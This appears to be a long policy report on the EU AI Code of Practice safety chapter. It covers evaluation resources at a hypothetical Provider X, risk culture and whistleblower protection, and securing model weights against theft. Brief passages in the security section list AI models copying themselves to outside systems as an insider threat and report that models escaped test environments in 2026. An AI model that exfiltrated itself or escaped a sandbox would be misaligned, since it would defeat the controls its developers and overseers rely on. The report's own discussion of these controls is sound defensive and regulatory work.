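| Money | €90 million a year (0.9% of turnover), without computing power | X can pay for specialists and outside evaluators | Whether money was ever the limit |
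| Computing power | 8% of research computing power budgeted, 6% delivered | The teams had real capacity, but less than planned | What X counts as safety work, and whether the hours came when evaluators needed them |
| Days per evaluation | Biology and chemistry 24, cyberattacks 22, manipulation 20, loss of control 11 | Three of the four match the Code's example | The quality of the tests |
| Model access | Version with the fewest safeguards: own evaluators from day 1, outside evaluators from day 6 | Both groups could test what the model knows | Whether outside evaluators had enough time left |
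| Requests for more | 14 made, 11 granted, 3 refused | Staff ask, and somebody answers | Needs that nobody raised |

The record is most useful where it reflects badly on X. The loss-of-control team had only 11 days because training overran and the launch date was not moved. Under the Code, the time allowed depends on the risk and the method, so the launch date does not justify the short period. The head of research also rejected the team's request for nine more days, which is one of the three refusals in the record. Because the 11 days and the refusal appear on the same page, the risk committee can see what happened and postpone the launch.

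The gap in computing power means that a quarter of the planned hours were not provided. A half-year average can hide the most serious shortfalls, because a team may get its hours in quiet months but lose them in the four weeks before a release, when they matter most. X therefore also needs the figure for those weeks.

If X had refused no requests, that could mean either that the company is generous or that its staff have stopped asking. Internal audit can find out which by interviewing evaluators, and it can check the other lines against payroll and X's data centre logs.

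### Two cases from OpenAI's history

The two best-known cases in which stated and actual resources seem to have differed predate the Code. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything near that share and managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Both team leaders left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled for computing power.

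The promise was hard to check. Its base was fixed at July 2023, so the promised amount became a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company added data centres. It also had no yearly schedule, so a slow first year did not strictly break it.

In the other case, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models. GPT-4 had been tested for about six months, and one tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some of the later tests also ran on earlier versions of a model, not the released one. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that the versions were practically identical. The efficiency argument is reasonable for automated tests, which run faster on more machines, but weaker for studies that measure how much a model helps human volunteers,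 because more computing power does not make the volunteers work faster.

OpenAI has since signed the Code, under which it would have to justify spending only a few days on a test in a full assessment. Outsiders cannot see whether signatories keep to the 20 days, because the published summaries of Model Reports need not describe evaluators' resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and was adding new monitoring with that overhead. The percentage matches OpenAI's 2023 promise only by coincidence, since the promise was for research on aligning future systems and the 2026 figure is the extra computing power used for monitoring. The overhead does suggest that the company will now accept a large and visible increase in computing for safety.

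Signatories have to implement the measures in their Framework, so a promise like OpenAI's 20% share would be binding under the Code if a signatory wrote it there, but not if it appeared only in a blog post. This gives companies a reason to keep numbers out of their Frameworks.

### What companies disclose now

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-led research and development used about 12%. These figures are self-reported and cover only one week.

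Anthropic has promised to make such figures easier to trust. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that evaluators from several outside organisations will work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, and will monitor the figures. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that the company will publish its new measures regularly. A series would be much more useful than a single number because it would show whether the share drops before a release.

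Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 is a less helpful guide to safety resources, but it gives a sense of scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as showing $131 billion on hand and commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power. One percentage point of those commitments is $8 billion, so whether safety gets 6% or 7% matters a great deal. Money is unlikely to limit a company in that position. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. On its cover, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. That duty gives directors legal room to spend more on safety than profit alone would justify, but does not specify how much.

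A prospectus also has a different purpose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that a prospectus covers harms only as costs to the company. He wants a separate public statement on who supervises the AI and whether those people have enough time, information and power to reverse its decisions. A risk committee should ask similar questions under Measure 8.2, and it could not answer any of them from a total budget.

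### Why there is no benchmark

Companies do not agree on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company can record a filter that blocks dangerous requests as safety spending or as a running cost of the product.

Companies can also choose what to divide by when they report how much computing power goes to safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. In its hypothetical example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 4% for other research (which includes safety), 4% for safeguard filters and 19% for customers, and the rest is mostly idle. That company could truthfully report a safety share of 4% of the total, 6% of its research computing power,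 or 8% of the total with the filters included.

Auditing would narrow the range but not eliminate it. In a longer version of the paper with the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job by type, user, model and processor hours. They think extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total computing power, the error would exceed the whole safety share in their example.

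Even a perfect measurement would not show how much is enough. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post, suggests spending 25% of compute on safety once models score 205 on a general index of capability. The figure comes from nuclear plants, where safety often takes 20–30% of capital costs. But the cost of a containment building is a poor guide to the cost of research on an unsolved problem, and ptd presents 25% as a feasible first step rather than an adequate level.

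*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving some computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody can yet measure. Gan also finds that committing to a constant share in advance has little downside, unless the safety work itself advances capabilities. This gives some support to a fixed minimum, but safety work may often advance capabilities in practice.

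For now, days per evaluation is the best candidate for a benchmark. The Code already gives a figure for it, a business day means the same at every company, and outside evaluators can confirm how many days they received. The ratio of delivered to budgeted computing power is also promising. It measures a company against its own plan, which avoids most of the argument about definitions as long as the company does not change them midway. Total spending is the weakest of the three because it rises with salaries, and a company can double it without giving evaluators any more days with the model.

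## Building a healthy risk culture and showing it

Evaluators with enough time and computing power may still play down a bad result if they expect to suffer for reporting it. Measure 8.3 addresses this by committing signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and to take appropriate measures so that everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1 takes "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk".

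That is the whole obligation. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, it is followed by seven "examples of indicators", joined by "and/or". The anonymous staff survey that critics cite as overreach is one of these examples, so a signatory that never surveys its staff has not broken the Code, provided it can show by other means that people speak up. Following the arrangement in Measure 8.1 gives a signatory a presumption of fulfilment, but meeting all seven indicators does not.

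An example in the Code becomes binding if a company promises it in its Framework. METR's sample Framework has a heading for risk culture. If Provider X promises a yearly survey under that heading, it has to run one.

### What a company can prove on paper

| Indicator | What X can document | What the documents leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | The chief executive presented the Framework to all staff in March | What the chief executive said about slow testers in April |
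| Open challenge | Minutes with objections and the replies to them | Objections that nobody dared to make |
| Incentives and independence | Bonus plans, reporting lines, contracts | Informal rewards, such as who gets the interesting projects |
| Anonymous surveys | Questions, response rates, results by team | The views of people who did not reply |
| Reporting channels in use | Number of reports, dates, action taken | Whether few reports mean few problems |
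| Yearly notice of the whistleblower policy | The email and the public web page | Whether staff trust the policy |
| No retaliation | Pay, promotions and departures of people who reported | Colleagues who stop inviting someone to meetings |

The yearly notice is the easiest indicator to prove but the least informative, because a company can send it and still punish staff who act on it.

Bonus plans are more useful. The separation rule in Measure 8.1 does not cover pay, but the indicator on incentives does, and an outsider can check a bonus plan by reading it. Shares are harder to deal with. Many people at AI developers, including safety researchers, own shares or options in their employer, so a successful launch makes them richer whatever their bonus plan contains.

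Two of the indicators describe results. The first is met only if a survey finds that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the Framework. The second requires staff to use the reporting channels and the company to act on what they report. A company that asks honestly and gets a bad answer therefore holds evidence against itself, which the AI Office can request, while a company that never asks has no such evidence. The Office could remove much of this problem by announcing that it will give credit for bad results that a signatory found itself and acted on.

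The number of reports is also hard to interpret. If X's 3,000 staff file none in a year, they may have no concerns, not know about the channel, or not trust it. A lack of reports offers little reassurance in an industry where people missed warning signs before the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The law behind the last two indicators

Binding law also protects whistleblowers from retaliation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually known as the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to infringements of the Act. X would therefore have to follow these rules even if it ignored every indicator in Measure 8.3 or had never signed the Code.

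According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the Directive did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026. Before then, a whistleblower at an AI company was protected only if the report also concerned a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

The Directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and former staff, along with colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation for helping them. People who report are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and concerned a breach within the Directive's scope. They may use the company's own channel or go straight to an authority. They are protected for going public only if the authorities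 failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little.

A company with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel that keeps the reporter's identity confidential. It must acknowledge each report within seven days, appoint an impartial person to follow up, and give feedback within three months. It must also keep a record of every report. X can use that record, with names removed, as evidence for the indicator on reporting channels.

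The rule on proof is probably the most valuable part for an employee. Suppose an evaluator at X tells the AI Office in September 2026 that the company released a model after too little loss-of-control testing, which the evaluator believes breaches Article 55. In December the evaluator gets a poor appraisal and no bonus. In court, the evaluator has to show that they made the report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that X retaliated, and X must prove that it had justified grounds for the appraisal and the missing bonus. That will be difficult if the same manager praised the evaluator every year until then. Without this rule, the evaluator would have to prove X's motive, which an employee can rarely do.

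Under Article 24 of the Directive, no contract or company policy can waive these rights. Article 21 also protects people from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

### The AI Office's own channel

In late November 2025 the AI Office opened the reporting channel that the Code's drafters had asked for. Through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider can anonymously submit a report and documents in any EU language. The Office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox while the person stays anonymous. According to Pingen, the deadlines are seven working days for confirmation, fourteen working days for a decision on whether the Office is competent, and three months for feedback, or six in exceptional cases.

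Under Article 6(4) of the Directive, people who report to an EU office qualify for protection on the same terms as those who report to a national authority. The reporting channel also gives the AI Office evidence about a company's culture that the company did not write itself.

### Where the protection stops

The Directive protects reports of breaches of law, while the Code's indicator on retaliation covers information on systemic risks, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. A researcher who warns the AI Office about an alarming new capability that X is handling lawfully falls more clearly under the Code, but cannot sue X for failing to match an example in a voluntary text. The Directive also protects complaints to one's own employer, which the Code's indicator does not clearly cover because it refers to information for "competent authorities".

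Koivula and Koch point out in their guide for potential whistleblowers that it is also unclear whether risks arising solely from internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model, would qualify. That could be a serious gap, since a developer may use a powerful model in-house for months before releasing it to customers.

Koivula and Koch explain that protection also requires EU law to govern the whistleblower's professional relationship. An engineer in Paris on an American contract is protected, and so is one in California on a French contract, but one in California on an American contract is not. Most of the best-known signatories are American companies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded, notes that insiders in the United States may qualify for whistleblower protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, but need a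 lawyer to find out.

Employees in the EU rely on national laws, which vary in strength. All 27 member states have transposed the Directive, but Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) found in April that none fully complied with it. Koivula and Koch also expected a delay before every country extended its rules to cover the AI Act. X can avoid most of this uncertainty by promising the Directive's protections to all its staff in its own policy, wherever they work, and by extending them to concerns about systemic risk that involve no breach.

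### How bank supervisors assess culture

Bank supervisors began judging companies' culture after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, before the AI Office had to do so. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the finance ministries, central banks and regulators of major economies coordinate, published guidance on the task in April 2014. The FSB (2014) called weaknesses in risk culture a root cause of the crisis because they had led to failures in compliance.

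The guidance gives supervisors four areas to examine: tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision*, 2014). Measure 8.1 of the Code covers accountability, and the other three areas are close to the first three indicators in Measure 8.3.

The FSB said it wanted to help supervisors and firms reach a shared understanding of a firm's culture and have informed conversations with its board and senior managers. It did not offer a score. In its consultation draft of November 2013, the FSB said it had drawn on supervisors' experience and on round tables and meetings with people in the market. That is a respectable basis for guidance, but it does not show that banks that do well in the four areas fail less often.

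The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, distinguishes two sides of risk culture in its *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024). The formal side includes structures, procedures and policies, while the behavioural side appears in how people decide, lead and communicate. The ECB also looks at the group dynamics and shared mindsets behind that behaviour, which it regards as possible root causes of a bank's problems. Covington's *ECB publishes draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) summarises leadership tone as the board making sure that people adhere to the bank's culture and conveying that culture consistently inside and outside the bank. Most of what X can document belongs to the formal side.

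According to Allen & Overy's *Culture matters*, the ECB assesses behaviour by interviewing board members and staff about how seriously they take compliance from day to day, and it has tried out "deep dives" into risk culture at a small group of banks. *Auditing Risk Culture* (2025), by the European confederation of internal auditors (ECIIA), lists board dynamics and the embedding of values at every level among the ECB's concerns.

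The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, has gone furthest in this direction. From about 2011 it employed organisational psychologists alongside its financial specialists. They study documents, survey and interview managers, and sit in on board meetings to watch how members reach decisions. An observer at X's risk committee might notice things the minutes would rarely record, for instance that nobody disagrees once the head of research has spoken, or that the chief risk officer's item always comes last and gets five minutes.

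It is hard to establish whether any of this makes banks safer. The Dutch bank's public evidence consists mainly of its own case descriptions, with no comparison to similar banks that were not reviewed. In 2024, after a decade of attention to governance and culture, the ECB concluded that banks' progress had "not generally been sufficient". That finding is consistent with supervision of culture working slowly or not working well. Interviews and observation find things that written policies leave out, so the case for using them to understand a bank's culture is stronger than the case for using them to improve it.

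The ECB never finalised its draft. ECB (2026) announced in June that a report "focused exclusively on good practices" would replace it, with publication planned for the first quarter of 2027. The replacement is part of a wider review that stresses that supervisory guidance is non-binding. The AI Office will therefore not find a settled European method of assessing culture in banking this year.

Bank supervisors also have a firmer legal basis for assessing culture. Article 98(7) of the Capital Requirements Directive expressly includes a bank's "corporate culture and values" in the supervisor's review, and Article 55 of the AI Act has no similar wording. Frank Elderson, a senior ECB supervisor, cited Article 98(7) in reply to critics who accused the ECB of exceeding its mandate by supervising culture and attending board meetings.

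### A staff survey at Provider X

X runs its first risk culture survey in October. An outside firm sends it to all 3,000 employees, and X never sees individual answers. The central statement is "I can raise a concern about systemic risk without harming my career". The figures are invented.

| Team | Staff | Replies | Response rate | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, support and administration | 1,300 | 1,000 | 77% | 90% |
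| Product and engineering | 1,100 | 660 | 60% | 85% |
| Research, other than safety | 450 | 300 | 67% | 80% |
| Evaluation and safety research | 90 | 40 | 44% | 35% |
| Risk, incidents and internal audit | 60 | 50 | 83% | 80% |
| Whole company | 3,000 | 2,050 | 68% | 86% |

If X reported only the 86%, it would appear to have a healthy culture even though just 14 of the 40 evaluators who replied feel safe raising a concern. Evaluators are the people most likely to have a concern, but they account for only 2% of the replies, so their answers barely affect the overall figure. Without them it would be 87%, and if all 40 had disagreed it would still be 85%. Sales staff readily agree that they feel safe, perhaps because they have never had to raise a concern.

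Fifty of the evaluation team's 90 members did not reply, which is also a finding. If all 50 feel safe, the true share who feel safe is 71%, and if none do, it is 16%. Even 71% is below every other team's result. The standard formula gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for 40 replies out of 90, but that holds only if those who did not reply feel the same as those who did. Frightened people may be more likely to ignore a survey from their employer, even an anonymous one.

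X could learn more from questions about events than from questions about comfort. It also asks whether staff had a concern about systemic risk in the past year that they kept to themselves, and 12 of the 40 evaluators answer yes. The log of the reporting channel has no entry from that period about model testing. Twelve unspoken concerns alongside an empty log are better evidence than a comfort score. To find out whether staff understand the Framework, the survey asks who decides if the head of research and the chief risk officer disagree about a release. People who merely believe that they understand it will often get this wrong. (The answer is the risk committee.)

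To protect anonymity, the outside firm publishes no result for a group with fewer than ten replies, so the eight internal auditors share a row with the risk and incident teams. If the loss-of-control team has 15 members and only seven reply, it gets no result of its own, although its answers are among the most important. For such teams, the firm has to hold confidential interviews and report only the themes. It also paraphrases written comments, because colleagues can recognise one another's style.

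At X, the interviews explain the 35%. The risk committee knew from its resource record that the head of research had refused the loss-of-control team more testing days. It did not know that the person who made the request then lost the lead on the next project. Nobody had called this a punishment, and perhaps nobody intended it as one, but the whole team saw it that way. X can now address this specific problem and ask the same questions again six months later.

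### What happens when the score becomes a target

Suppose the supervisory board ties part of the executives' bonus to raising the company average of 86%. The easiest way to raise it is to work on the largest team. Lifting sales, support and administration from 90% to 95% adds 2.4 points to the average. Lifting the evaluators from 35% to 85%, a much larger improvement in the team that needs it most, adds only one point.

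X can also raise the score without changing its culture. Managers can remind their staff that a good result helps everyone. X can move the survey from the weeks after a launch to a quiet month, or soften the statement to "X takes safety seriously". The next survey might then show 91% even though the evaluators are as frightened as before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

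X would do better to use the survey to decide where to look. The wording and the month would stay the same each year, and the outside firm would send the team results to the risk committee before the executives see them. If the board wants to offer a reward, it can tie it to follow-up, such as whether X held interviews within two months in every team that scored below 60%. Executives could game that too, by holding perfunctory interviews, but they would still have to talk to people in the low-scoring teams.

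### What is known about AI companies

A well-known failure of risk culture at an AI developer came to light in May 2024, before the Code existed. Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention the promise, and those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause allowing it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. OpenAI released former staff from the promise.

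Few of the documents in X's table would have revealed this. A company can send its yearly notice and keep its reporting log in order while its exit agreements silence everyone who leaves. If OpenAI never took anyone's equity, it could also have claimed that it had not retaliated, since the Code's indicator lists detrimental actions but not threats. The Directive prohibits threats of retaliation too. Today such a clause could not stop someone whose contract falls under EU law from reporting a breach of the AI Act, but it might still stop them from saying in public that the company is growing too fast. An auditor who wants to know whether staff can speak freely should therefore read the exit agreements as well as the whistleblower policy.

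In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter on the right to warn about advanced AI. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk, to create an anonymous way to raise such concerns, to support open criticism and to refrain from retaliation. The last three requests have close counterparts in Measure 8.3, which does not mention non-disparagement agreements by name.

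OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its exit agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and it later promised in its scaling policy that such clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. In mid-2025, OpenAI was still the only large developer with its full whistleblower policy online, according to the Future of Life Institute's company ratings. OpenAI published the policy after a scandal, so a published policy is weak evidence that a company's culture was healthy all along.

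The Code's example of tone from the top is that leaders communicate the Framework clearly to staff. At some developers, outsiders cannot check even this, the simplest indicator. Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' published safety frameworks with the Code's measures and found no published framework for three of the companies.

Statements by staff give some evidence of a company's risk culture, though they come mostly from people who have little to lose. On leaving OpenAI's superalignment team, Jan Leike also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In July 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, a competitor, for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it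 is to let values govern actions, but he did not describe a particular decision. People who leave are more likely to be unhappy than their former colleagues, who have reasons to be polite about their employer.

Survey results broken down by team, with the same questions asked over several years, would be far better evidence, but no large developer appears to have published any. Signatories that run such surveys may prefer to keep the results confidential, since bad ones would be embarrassing and pressure to publish could distort the answers. The AI Office can still ask to see them under Measure 10.1.

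## Securing models and infrastructure

Clear roles, well-funded tests and outspoken staff do not help much once somebody has copied a model's weights. The weights, which the Code calls parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who has them can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Doing so costs little compared with building a model. A report on securing model weights by the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Processing a thousand tokens (pieces of words) with a finished model cost less than half a cent.

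Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models and the physical infrastructure that holds them well enough to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the duty lasts until the signatory publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them. A signatory that stops selling a model but keeps an archived copy must therefore still protect that copy.

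### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security must withstand. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The signatory must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities when setting the goal.

The glossary describes an outside attack as roughly comparable to an operation by ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target when they start. Insider threats include disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who get themselves hired, AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems, and accidental leaks.

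The Code takes its description of the outside attacker almost word for word from RAND, which sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) and defines a security level (SL) for each. A system at a given level can probably stop most attacks by the corresponding class. The table follows the definitions in RAND's 2024 report, as reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

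| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | Typical example | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker choosing easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicate (the class also includes insiders) | SL3 |
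| **Code's minimum** | **Ten experienced professionals** | **Months** | **€1 million** | **Outside attacker who does not work for a state** | **Roughly SL3** |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | Standard operation by a state-sponsored group | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | Top priority of a leading intelligence service | SL5 |

The Code does not expressly require a signatory to plan for attacks by states. A signatory must do so only if it expects such attacks, which gives companies a reason not to investigate the threat closely. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and X could hardly argue that none of them would be interested in one of the most capable models in the world. X's Security Goal therefore covers the outside attacker described in the Code, insiders (including X's own AI agents) and OC4 operations.

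### What changed from the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have settled the question more firmly, because it used RAND's levels directly.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | RAND's SL3 or equivalent | The company's own Security Goal, with the attackers above as a minimum |
| State attackers | At least SL4 if the company reasonably foresees OC4 attackers | Only as "other expected threat actors" |
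| What to protect | Weights, algorithmic insights, training data and training code | Mainly weights |
| Listed controls | Illustrations | Required, unless an alternative achieves the same objective |
| Confidential computing | "If feasible" | "As appropriate" |

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that it moved away from prescribing tools after feedback that the previous version was too prescriptive. The final chapter partly reverses that choice. It is stricter about the security measures providers must use and less strict about the result they must achieve.

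Removing SL3 as a formal minimum is defensible, because RAND offered its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company had reached SL3. The RAND report is still relevant, because Measure 7.3 requires companies to explain how far their security aligns with standards or guidance and gives that report as an example.

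The Code's decision to leave out algorithmic insights (methods that make training more efficient) is harder to assess. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that such methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a thief could save years of work. But a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a small criminal group could use stolen weights. Prioritising weights is therefore reasonable for terrorism and crime, but less so for a state racing to build its own models.

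### The five groups of measures

Appendix 4 lists security objectives in five groups, with one or more measures for each. The list is a minimum, because signatories also have to meet their Security Goal. Appendix 4 omits approval of sensitive access by several people, two independent layers of security, and checks on suppliers, all of which are in RAND's benchmark for SL3. A signatory could therefore implement every measure in the appendix and still miss its Security Goal.

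General security covers the measures any careful company takes: strong passwords with a second proof of identity, filters for suspicious emails, rules on USB sticks, and prompt software updates. The network must also identify each device before letting it connect, and must not trust a device just because it is inside the building. RAND puts most of these measures at its two lowest security levels. The measures matter because an attacker may find it easier to start with an employee's laptop than with the server that holds the weights. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

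The second group protects unreleased weights, including those of models on sale that customers can send requests to but not download. The company must keep a register of every device that stores a copy, and an alarm must go off if someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage. The company must encrypt stored weights, keep the keys on a tamper-resistant chip, and decrypt the weights only into temporary memory. It must also restrict entry to its data centres. The register may be one of the harder requirements to meet. In *Security*, a talk on data centres hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

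The measures on interfaces are based on the idea that researchers need to use a model much more often than they need to copy it. The company approves by name each person and program with access to the weights and checks the list at least every six months. A security team or an automated tool examines the interface software for flaws. The company also limits how fast data can leave. A thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. The company still needs a faster route for moving weights between its own data centres and has to guard it separately.

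Measures against insiders include background checks on anyone who has or might get access to the weights, and training in recognising and reporting suspicious colleagues. The checks can also apply to outside evaluators. For models, the Code lists sandboxes, which are sealed environments that limit what a model can reach, and checks of training data for tampering. Sandboxes can fail, and in 2026 several developers disclosed that models had got out of test environments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show an employee material that the employee has no permission to see. A developer cannot run a background check on an AI agent, so it has to give each agent narrower permissions than the engineer who uses it has.

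The last group, assurance, tests whether the rest works. It includes outside reviews, red teams (people hired to attack the company), bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), a secure channel for such reports, and tests of staff integrity. It also includes software that monitors every network and device for intruders, and a team that responds to its alerts.

### Replacing a listed measure at Provider X

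A signatory may replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, for example because its systems are unusual. It must then justify the alternative in the Model Report under Measure 7.3.

X wants to do this for confidential computing. A normal server holds weights unencrypted in memory while the model runs, so anyone who controls the server can read them. With confidential computing, the weights stay in a protected part of the hardware that even the server's administrator cannot read. The hardware also has to show that it is running the approved software before it receives the key to decrypt the weights. A third of X's AI chips are too old to support confidential computing, and X wants to use them until 2028.

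X could argue that confidential computing is not "appropriate" in its case. RAND lists it only at SL4, and only "when available", so the argument would be reasonable for a company that expected no attackers more capable than a group of ten criminals. But X has included OC4 attackers in its Security Goal, so it has to show that its alternative meets the objective of preventing unauthorised access to weights during use.

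| Who might read the weights | X's alternative on the older chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who has broken into X's network | The servers run only software that X has signed, accept no remote logins, and send data out through one gateway limited to 1 megabyte a second | A red team's report |
| An X administrator | Two people approve and attend every maintenance session | Six months of session logs |
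| An AI agent | No agent has an account on these servers | The account list, which internal audit checks monthly |
| A technician in the data centre | Locked cages, cameras, and entry only in pairs | Inspection records |

The technician is the weak point, since two colluding technicians could attach a device that reads the memory. The alternative also depends on X controlling the building. In a rented data centre, the owner's staff hold the keys to the cages, so X uses the alternative only on its own premises. METR's sample Framework has a section on security mitigations where X could describe this rule in general terms. The justification itself goes in the Model Report:

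> We do not use confidential computing on older chips in our own data centres. Those servers run only signed software, accept no remote logins and send data out through a single gateway. At the gateway's speed limit, copying the model would take 23 days, and our security team receives an alert after ten minutes of unusual traffic. Two technicians working together could still read the weights from memory. Vetting, cameras and surprise inspections reduce that risk but do not eliminate it. We will not run more capable models on these chips, and will retire them by March 2028.

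This gives the AI Office something to check, such as the gateway's settings. It could also ask why X considers the remaining risk acceptable when its Goal covers state-sponsored groups, which might well bribe two technicians. X has no very good answer and may have to retire the chips earlier. If X had written only that it uses "industry-leading layered defences with equivalent protection", the AI Office would not have learned of the weakness.

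### Staging the measures as models improve

The Code lets signatories strengthen their security in stages as their models become more capable. They need not guard a partly trained model as strictly as a finished one, but they must plan ahead, because a thief can continue training a stolen model.

Security can take much longer to build than a model. The Framework must describe which security measures each risk tier requires, so X can plan security for the next tier as early as it plans staffing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may one day need the two highest security levels to plan now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks. Their advice concerns algorithmic insights, but the buildings and vetting would also help protect model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for the highest level, draws on US government specifications for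 rooms that hold classified information and for shielding against electromagnetic leaks. Nobody can build such rooms and install such shielding in the 110 days or so between two major releases.

### The exemption for weaker models

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Securing such a model would achieve little, because a thief could download a better one.

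The exemption covers more models as downloadable ones catch up. In December 2026, the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If X's models match the best closed ones at release, a downloadable model would overtake each one in general ability after about three months, but in cybersecurity only after six or seven. With a release every 110 days, X would have to protect its newest model, the one before it and anything in development. The model from two releases back, about 220 days old, would be exempt.

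This calculation assumes a strict reading. The Code does not define "inferior" or specify which capabilities count. If an average benchmark score were enough, X could stop protecting a model after three months even though no downloadable model matched its hacking skills. The chapter's ninth recital calls for interpretation by purpose, so the better reading is that X's model has to be weaker in every capability that matters for systemic risk. The comparison is also between single versions, so X should use the version of its model with the fewest safeguards, because that is the most useful one to steal.

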